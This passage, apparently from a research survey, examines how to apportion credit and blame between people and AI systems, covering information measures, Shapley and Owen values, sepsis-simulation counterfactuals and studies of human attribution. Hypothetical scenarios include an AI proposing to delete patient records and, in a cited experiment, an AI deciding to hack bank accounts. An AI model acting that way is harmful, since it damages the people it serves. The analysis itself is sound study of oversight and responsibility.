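The researchers tested the measure on 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had language models polish the full text, or write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Scores were highest for the polished texts and decreased in the order listed. Three annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of examples, and their judgements matched the scores in 96% of cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers only included pairs whose scores differed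 by more than 0.1, and the instructions defined human contribution as the proportion of information that the human provided. The annotators' judgements can therefore support the claim that the score fits this definition, but not that the definition is a good one.

Unlike the ResQu formula, this one can be applied to a single decision, but the results are extreme. If the person in the veto example rejects a proposal, their contribution is 100%, because their answer fully explains why nothing happened. If they approve it, their contribution is 0.14%, because the approval gives almost no information about which of the 1,024 actions the hospital will carry out. Adding up the information over many decisions brings the figure back to 0.8%.

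A more basic problem is that the measure doesn't count choosing from a menu, because it compares only the prompt with the final text. A person who asks for four poems on a theme and picks the best gets the same score as someone who was offered only that poem and accepted it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing AI-generated material can be a significant creative contribution, and that informational contribution should not be equated with originality.

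Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to Xie and colleagues' baseline, a model with no prompt, because even the least informative real request describes a task. They instead compare a document with one that the AI writes from the task description alone, as one might compare a doctor with a typical colleague. They extract the document's content, for example as a list of claims, and remove it piece by piece. At each stage, the AI rebuilds the document from what is left. They stop when the rebuilt version is no more surprising than the comparison document, and the score is the proportion of content removed.

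The method never scores the original wording, so it can recognise the contribution of someone who finds the flaws in a scientific paper and has an AI write them up as a review. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays, the scores separated documents based on human ideas from those an AI wrote from a generic request, and paraphrasing or translating the text changed the scores little.

### The best of four

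Choosing from a menu shows most clearly how a choice can carry little information but add a lot of value. Suppose the AI draws up four treatment plans whose values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 points. It can't tell which is best, so without the person the hospital carries out one at random, and v(A) = 5. The person has no plan of their own, so v(H) = v(none) = 0, but they can always recognise the best of the four.

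The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 1, v(AH) is 6.03 and the person's Shapley share is

½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (6.03 − 5) ≈ 0.5

If the standard deviation is 10, v(AH) is 15.3 and the person's share is about 5.1. The person makes the same two-bit choice in both cases, but their part of the total rises from 9% to 34%. The AI's share also rises, from 5.5 to 10.1, because choosing adds more value when the plans vary more, and the formula splits that added value equally.

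The next table extends this illustration to other menu sizes.

| Options on the menu | Bits in the choice | Best option, in standard deviations above the mean | Person's share, standard deviation 1 | Person's share, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.03 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.42 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.9 | 8.8 |

A one-bit choice between two very different plans earns more than a four-bit choice among sixteen similar ones. Each further bit doubles the number of plans the person must assess but earns less than the bit before.

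Machine-learning researchers call this procedure best-of-n, usually with a scoring program in place of the person. They often count its information differently, by how far the selection shifts the distribution of outputs from what the AI would produce by itself. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines the standard formula for this shift, log n − (n − 1)/n, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it as an upper bound. For four options, the formula gives 0.92 bits, which is less than 2 because the AI might have produced an equally good plan without any selection. This formula doesn't include the spread of values either.

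A third approach measures the value of information instead of its quantity. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as what it adds for a person who already has information of their own. For someone who makes perfect use of the advice, this is the leave-one-out contribution v(AH) − v(H). An AI that provides a thousand bits the person already knew adds nothing.

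### Decoys and padding

Measures based on outcomes have a weakness that the best-of-four example makes easy to see. Keep the standard deviation at 1 and add a fifth plan to the menu, a decoy that would cost 1,000 points. The person never picks it, so the hospital carries out the same plan as before and v(AH) is still 6.03. But an AI that picks at random now has one chance in five of picking the decoy:

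v(A) = (4 × 5 − 1,000) / 5 = −196

person's share = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (6.03 + 196) ≈ 101

AI's share = ½ × (−196 − 0) + ½ × (6.03 − 0) ≈ −95

The person's share is now about 200 times as large because they avoided a plan that anyone could see was terrible. The choice still carries two bits, since the person only ever considers the original four plans.

A decoy greatly reduces the AI's share, so the company that sells the AI would have no reason to add one. But an organisation that has to convince a regulator that its staff are in control might be tempted to. Decoys can also inflate the reviewers' credit by accident. A hospital that plants harmful proposals to test its reviewers should leave those cases out when it calculates shares.

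The effect disappears if the AI alone would carry out its own best option. Suppose the AI can rank the plans, and its top-ranked plan is worth 5.5 on average. Then v(A) is 5.5 with or without the decoy, and the person gets about 0.3. If the AI could identify the best plan as reliably as the person, the person would get nothing. A random pick is therefore a fair comparison only if the AI might realistically have carried out any option on the menu.

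Adding detail that makes no difference to the outcome can also inflate information measures. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, tested this on the measure of Xie and colleagues. They asked a language model to write a news article from a title and to include eight random codes, such as PX-7A9-A11. Such a code is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but nearly certain with it, so the person gets credit for almost all of its information. For one model, the codes raised the average human contribution from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller test on the same news articles, a title with eight codes scored higher than a summary of the article's key ideas.

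The researchers then kept each article fixed and changed only the prompt that the scoring model could see. One model's articles averaged 85% human with the full prompt and 15% with the codes removed from it. Amin and colleagues show that the score is an average over the parts of a text, weighted by each part's share of the total surprise. A decisive argument therefore gets no more weight than a meaningless code that is equally hard to predict. If an article makes up 80% of the surprise and scores 0.40, and a string of codes makes up the other 20% and scores 0.95, the whole text scores 0.51.

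The decoy raises the value of a choice without changing what the person chooses, while the codes add information without improving the article. Each manipulation affects only one of the two measures, so a hospital could detect either by calculating both value and information.

### Control and authorship

A large Shapley share is therefore weak evidence that a person is in control. The share depends on how much worse the default would have been, not on how many different outcomes the person could bring about. Someone who can pick one of four plans or reject them all has five options, so their choice carries at most 2.3 bits, however much is at stake. If the patient needs a dosing schedule that none of the four plans contains, the person can't get it by choosing, even if their share is 101 points.

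A few bits can give a person enough control if the aim is to avoid disasters and the person can reliably stop them. This kind of oversight is feasible because a reviewer doesn't have to supply as much information as the AI does. The number of bits matters more when the aim is for people to decide what gets made and in what form.

Information measures are better suited to showing who wrote the details. Amin and colleagues estimate that fluent AI-written prose carries about 1.4 bits per token (a word or part of one), so a 200-word plan carries very roughly 400 bits. Choosing the plan from a menu of four supplies about 0.5% of them. If the plan contains a wrong dose, the AI wrote the error and the doctor missed a chance to catch it, but a Shapley share can't distinguish between those roles.

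Even establishing authorship requires more evidence than the prompt and the finished text. Amin and colleagues point out that a prompt someone typed looks the same as one they pasted from an earlier conversation with an AI. They prove that when the record fits both histories, any method that relies on it must, for one of those histories, be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. A better language model can't solve this, but drafts and authenticated logs can help. The same problem arises with a menu if the doctor asked a second AI which plan to pick.

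The number of bits is also a poor measure of how important a detail is. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, make this point about mathematical research, where a short lemma from an AI may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. They argue that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning until someone specifies what is being measured, since time spent, length of text, number of proof steps and originality can all give different answers. They recommend that researchers describe who formulated the problem, found the solution, checked it and explained it. For a menu, the equivalent record would show who set the goal, who wrote the options, how the person chose among them and what would have happened if nobody had chosen.

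## What changes with several proposers, several reviewers or many rounds?

A hospital's AI system may consist of one model that generates treatment plans, one that ranks them, and a critic that removes the unsafe ones. The doctor's share depends heavily on whether these count as one player or three.

In the earlier case, the AI and the doctor are both necessary for an outcome worth 1, and each gets half. If the AI is instead counted as a generator, a ranker and a critic, all of them necessary, there are four players. The value stays at 0 until the last player joins, and each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 1/4. The doctor's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although the software, the doctor and the patient are the same as before. In general, an AI counted as n necessary parts gets n/(n + 1) of the credit. The hospital can increase its side's share in the same way. If a nurse and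 a pharmacist also have to sign the plan, and the AI counts as one player, the three people get 3/4 between them.

*Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012) describes how players can manipulate a rule of division by merging into one player or splitting into several. A vendor paid by its Shapley share, for example, would have a reason to list each module as a separate player.

### Interchangeable AIs

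Adding a copy of a player can have the opposite effect. Suppose the hospital licenses k AI systems, any of which would put the one good plan on the menu, and only the doctor can recognise it. The doctor adds the whole outcome except when joining before every AI, which happens in one order out of k + 1. The shares are therefore

doctor's share = k/(k + 1)

share of each AI = 1/(k(k + 1))

With two AI systems, the doctor gets 2/3 and each AI 1/6. With nine, the doctor gets 9/10 and each AI 1/90. With two or more, each AI's leave-one-out contribution is zero, because the hospital could do without any one of them.

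Copying can also raise a player's credit. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) examines markets for training data, where a seller can copy a dataset and offer it under several false names. In a submodular game, a player's marginal contribution never grows as more players join, and a player who makes copies never ends up with a smaller Shapley total. The case with the obvious diagnosis is submodular, since either the doctor or the AI alone would have brought the patient to 10 points, and each got 5. If the hospital counts the AI twice, three interchangeable players get 3.33 points each, and the AI's total rises to 6.67.

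A game with a necessary person is not submodular, because an AI adds nothing before the person joins and may add all the value afterwards. The main example combines features of both kinds of game. Counting the AI twice still gives the two copies together the 4 points that either would achieve alone, but it reduces their share of the joint effect, so the doctor's share rises from 4 to 4.67.

Under the Banzhaf index, two players' shares add up to what they would get if merged into one, a property Han and colleagues call 2-efficiency. One AI therefore can't gain or lose by posing as two. But if an outcome worth 1 requires the doctor and at least one of the two copies, the index gives each copy 1/4 and the doctor 3/4, for a total of 1.25.

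### Several reviewers, one disaster

Suppose the AI proposes deleting the patient records, which would lower the score by D points, and two reviewers would each reject the proposal. Under the automatic-execution baseline, the AI alone is worth −D. Every other coalition is worth 0, since either there is no proposal or someone rejects it. The three players can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | AI | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
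|---|---|---|---|
| AI, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | −D | +D | 0 |
| AI, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | −D | 0 | +D |
| Each of the four orders in which a reviewer joins before the AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all six orders | −D/3 | +D/6 | +D/6 |

With m reviewers, the AI does damage only when it joins first, which happens in one of every m + 1 orders. The next player to join then gets the credit for preventing the damage. The AI's share is therefore −D/(m + 1), and each reviewer's is D/(m(m + 1)). For a disaster of 1,000 points, the AI's share is −500 with one reviewer and −100 with nine. With two or more reviewers, each reviewer's leave-one-out contribution is zero, because another reviewer would have caught the proposal.

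The AI's share of the blame shrinks as reviewers are added, although its proposal is just as dangerous. This makes the Shapley share a bad measure of an AI's safety record, since a vendor could improve its figure by persuading customers to hire more reviewers. The precedence value avoids this by requiring the AI to join before the reviewers. The AI's share is then −D however many reviewers there are, and each of the m reviewers gets D/m.

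The dilution is much weaker when reviewers often miss things. In Anthropic's coding study, testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands. With one such reviewer and a proposal that would lose 1,000 points, the AI's average share is −932 and the reviewer's is 68. If a second reviewer misses commands independently of the first, the AI's share becomes −870 and each reviewer's becomes 62. Each reviewer's leave-one-out contribution is then about 118. If the two reviewers would catch exactly the same commands, their leave-one-out contributions are zero and their shares drop to 23 each.

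### Dividing between groups first

Guillermo Owen proposed a partial remedy in 1977. The Owen value starts from a list of groups, such as "the AI system" and "the staff". *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps. First, the groups play a game in which each group acts as one player and receives its Shapley value. The members of each group then use the Shapley value again to divide the group's share among themselves. In this step, any subset of a group's members is worth what it would get in the game between groups if the rest of the group were absent.

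If the generator, the ranker and the critic form one group, the doctor gets 1/2 again and each part of the AI gets 1/6. Splitting the AI further changes only the division inside its group. If the m reviewers form a group, the AI's share for the averted disaster is −D/2 for any m, and each reviewer gets D/(2m).

But somebody has to decide the groups. Suppose an outcome worth 1 requires a doctor and either of two AI systems. One system belongs to the hospital, and the other comes from an outside company.

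| Groups | Doctor | Hospital's AI | Outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The two AIs together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The doctor and the hospital's AI together | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the last row, the hospital's group can produce the whole outcome without the outside AI, so the group gets everything. Without the hospital's AI, the doctor could still have worked with the outside AI and got 1/2, while the hospital's AI would have got nothing without the doctor. The second step therefore gives the doctor 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. The doctor's share ranges from 1/2 to 3/4, depending on whether the groups are based on technology or ownership.

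*The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) calls the equal weighting of groups one of the Owen value's most controversial properties, and compares the Owen value with two rules that weight each group by its size. When every player is necessary, both rules give all players the same share, so the doctor would again get 1/4 if the AI were split into three parts.

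Their work also contains an example that counts against size weights for software. Two players are both necessary, and one of them forms a group with a third who contributes nothing. The Owen value gives the two necessary players half each and the third player nothing. Under either size-weighted rule, the group gets 2/3. A vendor could therefore raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a module that does nothing. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga suggest size weights for political parties, whose members are people with votes. An engineer chooses how many modules a program has, so that number is a poor basis for credit.

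Economists have worried about the opposite effect, that players can lose by joining forces. Three necessary players get 3/4 of the outcome when they act separately but only 1/2 as a group. This is called the Harsanyi paradox, after the economist John Harsanyi. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, models it as a negotiation in which each group puts forward one proposal, so members who merge give up their separate chances to make an offer. His remedy is to make the probability of choosing a group's proposal proportional to the group's size. In the 2012 version, he proves that the paradox then disappears in convex games, where marginal contributions never shrink as more players join. This remedy is sensible for a trade union, but for an AI system made of three modules it would restore the extra credit that grouping them was meant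 to remove.

### When one choice shapes the next menu

In many tasks, the AI draws up a new menu after each choice. Suppose its top-ranked treatment would improve a patient by 5 points today but leave only 1 point to gain tomorrow. The doctor instead picks a treatment that gains 3 points today and allows another that gains 7 tomorrow. Scoring each day separately gives the doctor −2 points for the first day and may credit the AI with an excellent menu on the second, even though the doctor's choice raised the two-day total from 6 points to 10.

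We can avoid this by defining the four worths for the whole course of treatment. But an inquiry into a failure usually concerns a particular decision, and changing that decision changes what both parties do afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues, whose sepsis simulation was discussed earlier, developed a method for this situation. In the failed treatment from the introduction, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and put the patient on mechanical ventilation. The alternative was to override the AI and give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

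1. The program works out which chance events are consistent with what happened. It replays the case with those events and the alternative action, and lets the patient, the clinician and the AI all respond. The change in the expected outcome is the total counterfactual effect of the action. Here the chance of success rises from 0 to 82%.
2. The program restores the original action but makes the clinician and the AI take the later decisions they would have taken after the override. The chance of success is now about 37 percentage points higher than in the actual case. This is the part of the effect that runs through later decisions.
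3. The remaining 45 points are the part that runs through the patient's condition.
4. The Shapley value divides the 37 points between the clinician and the AI. The worth of each coalition is the effect when only its members switch to their new decisions and everybody else repeats what they actually did.

The last step introduces another baseline. An absent clinician doesn't leave the room but acts exactly as in the record. With w for these worths, and w(none) = 0, the clinician's share is

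½ w(clinician) + ½ [w(both) − w(AI)]

For example, suppose that changing only the AI's later decisions would add 10 points, changing only the clinician's would add nothing, and changing both would add 40. The separate effects add up to only 10 of the 40 points. The Shapley value divides all 40, with 25 for the AI and 15 for the clinician.

In the actual case, the patient's condition accounts for 54.4% of the total effect. The clinician's blame of 73.5% for not overriding the AI is the sum of this part and, by subtraction, the 19.1% that runs through the clinician's own later decisions. The remaining 26.5% runs through the AI's later decisions, which someone new to the system could hardly foresee. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't say who should bear that share instead. A clinician who knew the system well could presumably foresee more of its responses and would carry more of the blame.

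### What the sepsis simulation found

In the simulation, treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier. A trust setting determines how often the clinician overrides the AI. The earlier results are based on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, and each action would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points.

The clinician's share of the effect that runs through later decisions fell as their trust in the AI increased, reaching zero at complete trust. A clinician who never overrides the AI doesn't respond to earlier events, so changing an earlier action can't have an effect through their later decisions. Such a clinician can still be to blame, because failing to override is itself an action, and the method can examine it in its first step, as it did at step 10.

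An earlier paper, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), explains why the total effect alone can mislead an inquiry into the AI. A different recommendation might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in, not because it was a better treatment. This was common in the paper's simulations. At a trust level of 0.6, some changes to the AI's actions would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. For close to 40% of these changes, the effect through the clinician's responses alone was more than 75 points.

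In these studies, the AI and the clinician are both computer programs that learned their strategies from slightly different models of the disease. Applying the method to a real ward would require a model of how patients respond and how doctors decide.

### Assumptions about luck

Even a perfect record of past cases wouldn't be enough, because nobody sees the same patient under two treatments. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. One is that the unobserved influences on each decision and each change in the patient's condition are independent of one another. The other, noise monotonicity, is that the possible results can be ordered so that more luck never leads to a lower result, whatever the circumstances. A patient who does unusually well under one treatment would then also do unusually well under another.

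How much blame someone gets can depend on the second assumption. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 60%, and a patient who received A has died. Under noise monotonicity, B works for everyone A works for, plus another 10% of patients. B would therefore have saved one fifth of the 50% for whom A fails, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is 20%. If the outcomes under the two treatments are independent, the chance is 60%. Both assumptions fit the same trial results, however many patients take part.

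The order of the results can matter too, and treatments have no natural order. In the 2023 work, some wrong orders made the estimates much less accurate in a simple movement game where the researchers knew the correct order. In the sepsis simulation, where they didn't know it, five other randomly chosen orders led to similar conclusions. Those conclusions rest on averages over thousands of actions, so they are less reassuring about a single figure like 73.5%. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. They suggest calculating a range for each effect instead, but the shares might then not add up to the total.

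### Counting every action as a player

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the Shapley value to a sequence in a different way, treating the successive actions of a single AI agent as the players. The worth of a set of actions is the actual result minus the result if a baseline strategy had chosen those actions instead. The shares add up to the difference between the agent's actual result and the result if the baseline had chosen every action.

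The method is meant to train agents whose rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. In one 100-step test, the first action determines whether the reward depends on the last action or on a coin toss. When it depends on the coin toss, the method gives the last action no credit, even if the agent wins. With noisy rewards, the method learned more reliably than the older methods in the comparison, but several of those did as well or better without noise.

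Another test shows how much the credit depends on the baseline strategy. An agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, because one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. When the baseline is a program that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost nothing, since that program would have taken them too. The credit goes instead to fetching the key, unlocking the door and the steps in the first room that the baseline gets wrong.

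Li and colleagues replay a case with the same luck only while the situation and the action match the record. Once either differs, the program draws new luck, which corresponds to the 60% answer in the example of the two treatments. They note that this assumption places no restriction on the task, and they prove that training on the redistributed rewards leaves the best strategy unchanged. That is enough for training, where only the strategy matters. But someone blamed for a patient's death could reasonably object that the other assumption gives 20%.

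Extending this approach to an AI and a person would bring back the problem of splitting. Suppose an AI draws up one plan, a doctor makes ten decisions in carrying it out, and all eleven actions are necessary. If every action is a player, the doctor gets 10/11 of the credit just because the doctor acted more often. The Owen value gives each party half if the doctor's ten actions are put in one group.

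## Is there a correct split that the rule could get right or wrong?

In the main example, the Shapley value gives the doctor 4 points and the AI 6. Alone, the doctor would have achieved 2 points and the AI 4, and the rule adds half of the 4-point joint effect to each. If there is a fact about how much of the joint effect each of them produced, the equal split could be wrong. Otherwise, the equal split is a convention, and we can only ask whether it is a good one.

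### When causes interact

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the question of how much each cause contributed to an effect sometimes has no answer. In Newtonian physics, it does have an answer. If gravity and electricity both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate each force without knowing the other, and the total force is their sum, so it makes sense to say how much of the force came from gravity.

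Sober contrasts this with the height of a plant, which depends on its genes and its environment. The plant needs both to grow at all, so no part of its height comes from the genes alone. A grower can measure only the difference a change makes. In an invented example, a plant from poor seed reaches 100 cm, better seed adds 30 cm, fertiliser adds 20 cm, and the two together add 50 cm. The improvement divides into 30 cm for the seed and 20 cm for the fertiliser, but the total height of 150 cm still can't be divided between genes and environment. If the two together add 90 cm instead, the improvement doesn't divide neatly either, because 40 cm of it appears only when both are present.

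A choice that is worth nothing without proposals is like those 40 cm. In the earlier case of the twenty plans, only the AI could find the good plan and only the doctor could recognise it, so removing either would have lost the whole outcome. That tells us what difference each of them made, but we won't find a half of the recovery that came from the doctor, however closely we examine the search, the menu and the choice. The AI's week of searching and the doctor's few seconds are measures of work, not parts of the patient's recovery.

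The rubber stamp under automatic execution is more like the particle. There is no joint effect, so on that baseline a rule that gave the person half of the 10 points would be wrong.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers hold that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Braham and van Hees proposed a way to measure degrees of causation in 2009, and Demirtas defended the view in 2022. Baron, Beebee and colleagues survey seven kinds of measure in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Philosophers' Imprint, 2025) and argue that we don't need degrees of causation at all.

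Of the two main kinds of measure, one measures how necessary a cause was and the other how close it came to being sufficient. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire. Oxygen scores higher on necessity, because nothing burns without it, while a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning. The lightning scores higher on sufficiency, because forests always contain oxygen but rarely burn.

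The four worths contain a version of each measure. The 2 points the doctor would achieve alone correspond to sufficiency, and the 6 points the hospital would lose without the doctor correspond to necessity. With two players, the Shapley value is the average of these two numbers. This reading is an illustration, not a published result, but it justifies the equal split better than the lack of any reason to favour one party does. It makes the split a compromise between two sensible ideas of what it means to contribute, though it is still unclear why both should have the same weight.

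Other measures divide the credit differently. Braham and van Hees, roughly, count the separate ways in which an outcome was caused and how many of these include each participant. In the earlier case with two interchangeable AI systems, the doctor can produce the result with either AI, which makes two ways. Both include the doctor and each AI is in one, so if we turn the counts into shares, the doctor gets 1/2 and each AI 1/4. The Shapley value gives them 2/3 and 1/6. A measure based on closeness in time, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore recommends, would favour the doctor because the doctor acts last.

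Baron and colleagues think that the underlying quantities are enough, without adding degrees of causation. In their example, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, but the second person's evaporates completely and the third's evaporates except for one drop. The first person seems more culpable than the third. Baron and colleagues argue that we can explain this by saying the first person caused more of the pollution, without saying that the first person was more of a cause.

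That reply works because the lake contains ten litres from one person and a drop from another, whereas the joint effect of a doctor and an AI has no such parts. A hospital can still follow the general advice by reporting what the hospital would lose without the doctor and what the doctor would achieve alone, while not calling either number the doctor's true contribution.

*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) defends the idea that causation in single events comes in degrees, and argues that a measure of it can be useful without being the only correct one. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them, which is little help to anyone who doesn't know which factors matter most.

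Baron and colleagues also draw on psychology. They suspect that when people rate causes on a scale, they may only be expressing how sure they are that something was a cause at all. Both sides cite the same experiments, which O'Neill and co-authors published in 2022. In one, participants judged businesses that had dumped waste. When more businesses were involved, participants rated each one as less of a cause, but their confidence did not fall, and some were completely certain that a business was a weak cause. Illari and colleagues seem to be right that such ratings express more than confidence.

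However, this doesn't show that the Shapley value is the correct measure, and Illari and colleagues don't believe there has to be one. The two papers disagree about whether to speak of degrees of causation, but they agree that several measures exist, that nothing singles out one of them for every purpose, and that degrees of causation can't settle how much moral responsibility someone has.

### The range of defensible splits

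If nothing determines how to divide the joint effect, one can report every reasonable division. Weitze (2025) develops this idea in *Causal Attribution Bounds* for two causes that occur in sequence, such as two advertisements that a customer sees. He argues that each cause must get full credit for its individual effect, but that the joint effect may be divided in any proportion.

Let λ be the fraction of the joint effect that goes to the doctor, anywhere from 0 to 1. In the main example,

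doctor's share = 2 + 4λ

AI's share = 4 + 4(1 − λ)

The doctor can therefore get anything from 2 to 6 points and the AI anything from 4 to 8, as long as the two shares add up to 10. The Shapley value sets λ to one half. The precedence value with the AI first sets it to 1, which gives the doctor 6 and the AI 4. Giving the doctor 7 and the AI 3 is outside the range because the AI would get less than the 4 points it could have achieved alone.

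The same calculation for some of the earlier cases shows how much the width of the range varies. The ranges are illustrative.

| Case | Joint effect | Person's range | AI's range | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, automatic execution | 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 and 6 |
| Main example, approval baseline | 8 | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Both necessary | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
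| Rubber stamp, automatic execution | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Physicians who saw a menu in the sepsis experiment | −30.4 | 16.7 to 47.1 | 0.8 to 31.2 | 31.9 and 16.0 |

When both parties are necessary, every split falls within the range. The range also depends on the baseline, and the approval baseline doubles its width by treating the AI's own 4 points as a joint product.

Weitze supports his definition by proving that a split meets his four conditions if and only if it gives each cause its individual effect and a share of the rest.

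- If outcomes are added together or measured in different units, credit changes accordingly.
- A cause that has no effect gets no credit.
- A cause that only ever helps never gets negative credit.
- A rule that credits the first cause for setting off the second must also hold it responsible for preventing the second.

The first two resemble Shapley's additivity and null player conditions, and Weitze also requires the shares to add up to the total. He omits symmetry, so symmetry is the condition that narrows the range to a single number. Someone who thinks skill, effort or timing should count can accept all the other conditions and still reject the equal split.

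These conditions do rule out some popular methods. Many advertisers use last-touch attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw. In the hospital example, this method would give the doctor all 10 points, including the 4 the AI would have reached alone.

A further complication arises when the first cause influences whether the second one happens. Suppose the doctor looks at this patient only because the AI raised the case. The 2 points that the doctor's own plan is worth now also depend on both parties, so the doctor's range widens to 0 to 6 and the AI's to 4 to 10. Weitze points out that there are two versions of the Shapley value in this situation. If removing the AI leaves the doctor at work, the doctor still gets 4 and the AI 6. If removing the AI also means that the doctor never sees the patient, the doctor gets 3 and the AI 7. Choosing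 between these versions is the same as the earlier choice of baseline for v(H).

The range can be narrow in practice. Weitze found a narrow range in a study of early-childhood programmes, whose design removed most of the joint effects, but a wide range in an experiment on how the framing of news affects political opinions.

### Smoking, asbestos and the choice of rule

Epidemiologists and courts face a similar problem when a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from lung cancer rates in a Norwegian study: 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both.

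They then imagine that each patient belongs to one of several types. Some would get cancer only from smoking, some only from asbestos, some only from the two together, some from either one, and some regardless of exposure. Under the simplest rule, a sole active cause bears all the responsibility, and two active causes bear half each. Nobody knows a given patient's type, so Luo and colleagues average over the possible types. This gives smoking 51.8% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.6% and the patient's background risk 2.7%.

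These numbers are the two-player Shapley value divided by the rate with both exposures, although Luo and colleagues derive the formula differently. Most of the 4.51% (3.01 points) is a joint effect, so Weitze's method would allow smoking's share to be anything from 18% to 85%.

Luo and colleagues also apply three other rules to the same data.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
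| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Larger share for background risk | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| More responsibility for smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| More responsibility for the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The rule that emphasises the workplace assigns asbestos 20% of the responsibility even for patients whose cancer came from smoking alone, because a negligent employer created a hazard. This violates Weitze's conditions, since the asbestos had no effect on those patients. A court might reasonably assign that share anyway, but it would then be judging the employer's conduct as well as dividing an effect among its causes.

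One practical advantage of the equal split is that we can calculate it without knowing how common each type is. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, 20 recover only if the doctor and the AI both take part, 20 recover if either does, and 60 don't recover. The doctor or the AI alone would save 20, and together they save 40. These totals would be the same if 20 patients needed only the doctor and another 20 needed only the AI. The equal split gives each party 20 recoveries in both situations. A rule that credits the AI fully when both are necessary, but splits the credit equally when either is enough, would give the AI 30 recoveries in the first situation and 20 in the second, and we can't tell from the totals which situation we are in.

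Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that neither factor ever protects anyone from the disease. The equivalent assumption often fails for a doctor and an AI, because a doctor can override a good plan. Even where it holds, the equal split isn't correct just because it is easy to calculate.

### How people assign credit and blame

If the split is a convention, it matters whether people accept it. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company. Each imagined writing a text at work with a partner, an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for 78, and rated how much authorship credit the partner deserved for various contributions. The researchers scored the ratings from −3 (none) to +3 (sole author).

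The AI usually got less credit than a colleague for the same contribution. Writing half of the text earned the AI an average score of −0.67 and the colleague −0.16, while writing all of it earned them 2.05 and 2.70. The gap was not always significant. A partner who gave ideas or feedback on request, the case closest to an AI proposer, scored −1.64 as an AI and −1.54 as a colleague. Both scores correspond to an acknowledgement without authorship, even though participants were told to assume the contribution was in the finished text.

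The four worths don't record whether a player is human, so the Shapley value can't reproduce this difference. But authorship also means being accountable for a text, which is why many journals refuse to list an AI as an author. Participants may have thought the AI contributed just as much but still shouldn't be an author.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a similar pattern for harm. Participants read about a human and an AI whose actions led to bank accounts being hacked, and rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. In one study, the researchers recruited 160 people and swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table compares the average ratings for the swapped and original roles.

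| Scenario | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 92 | 25 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whichever of them gave the order. Yet they thought the two were about equally necessary, since their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without each party did not differ significantly in either scenario. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order.

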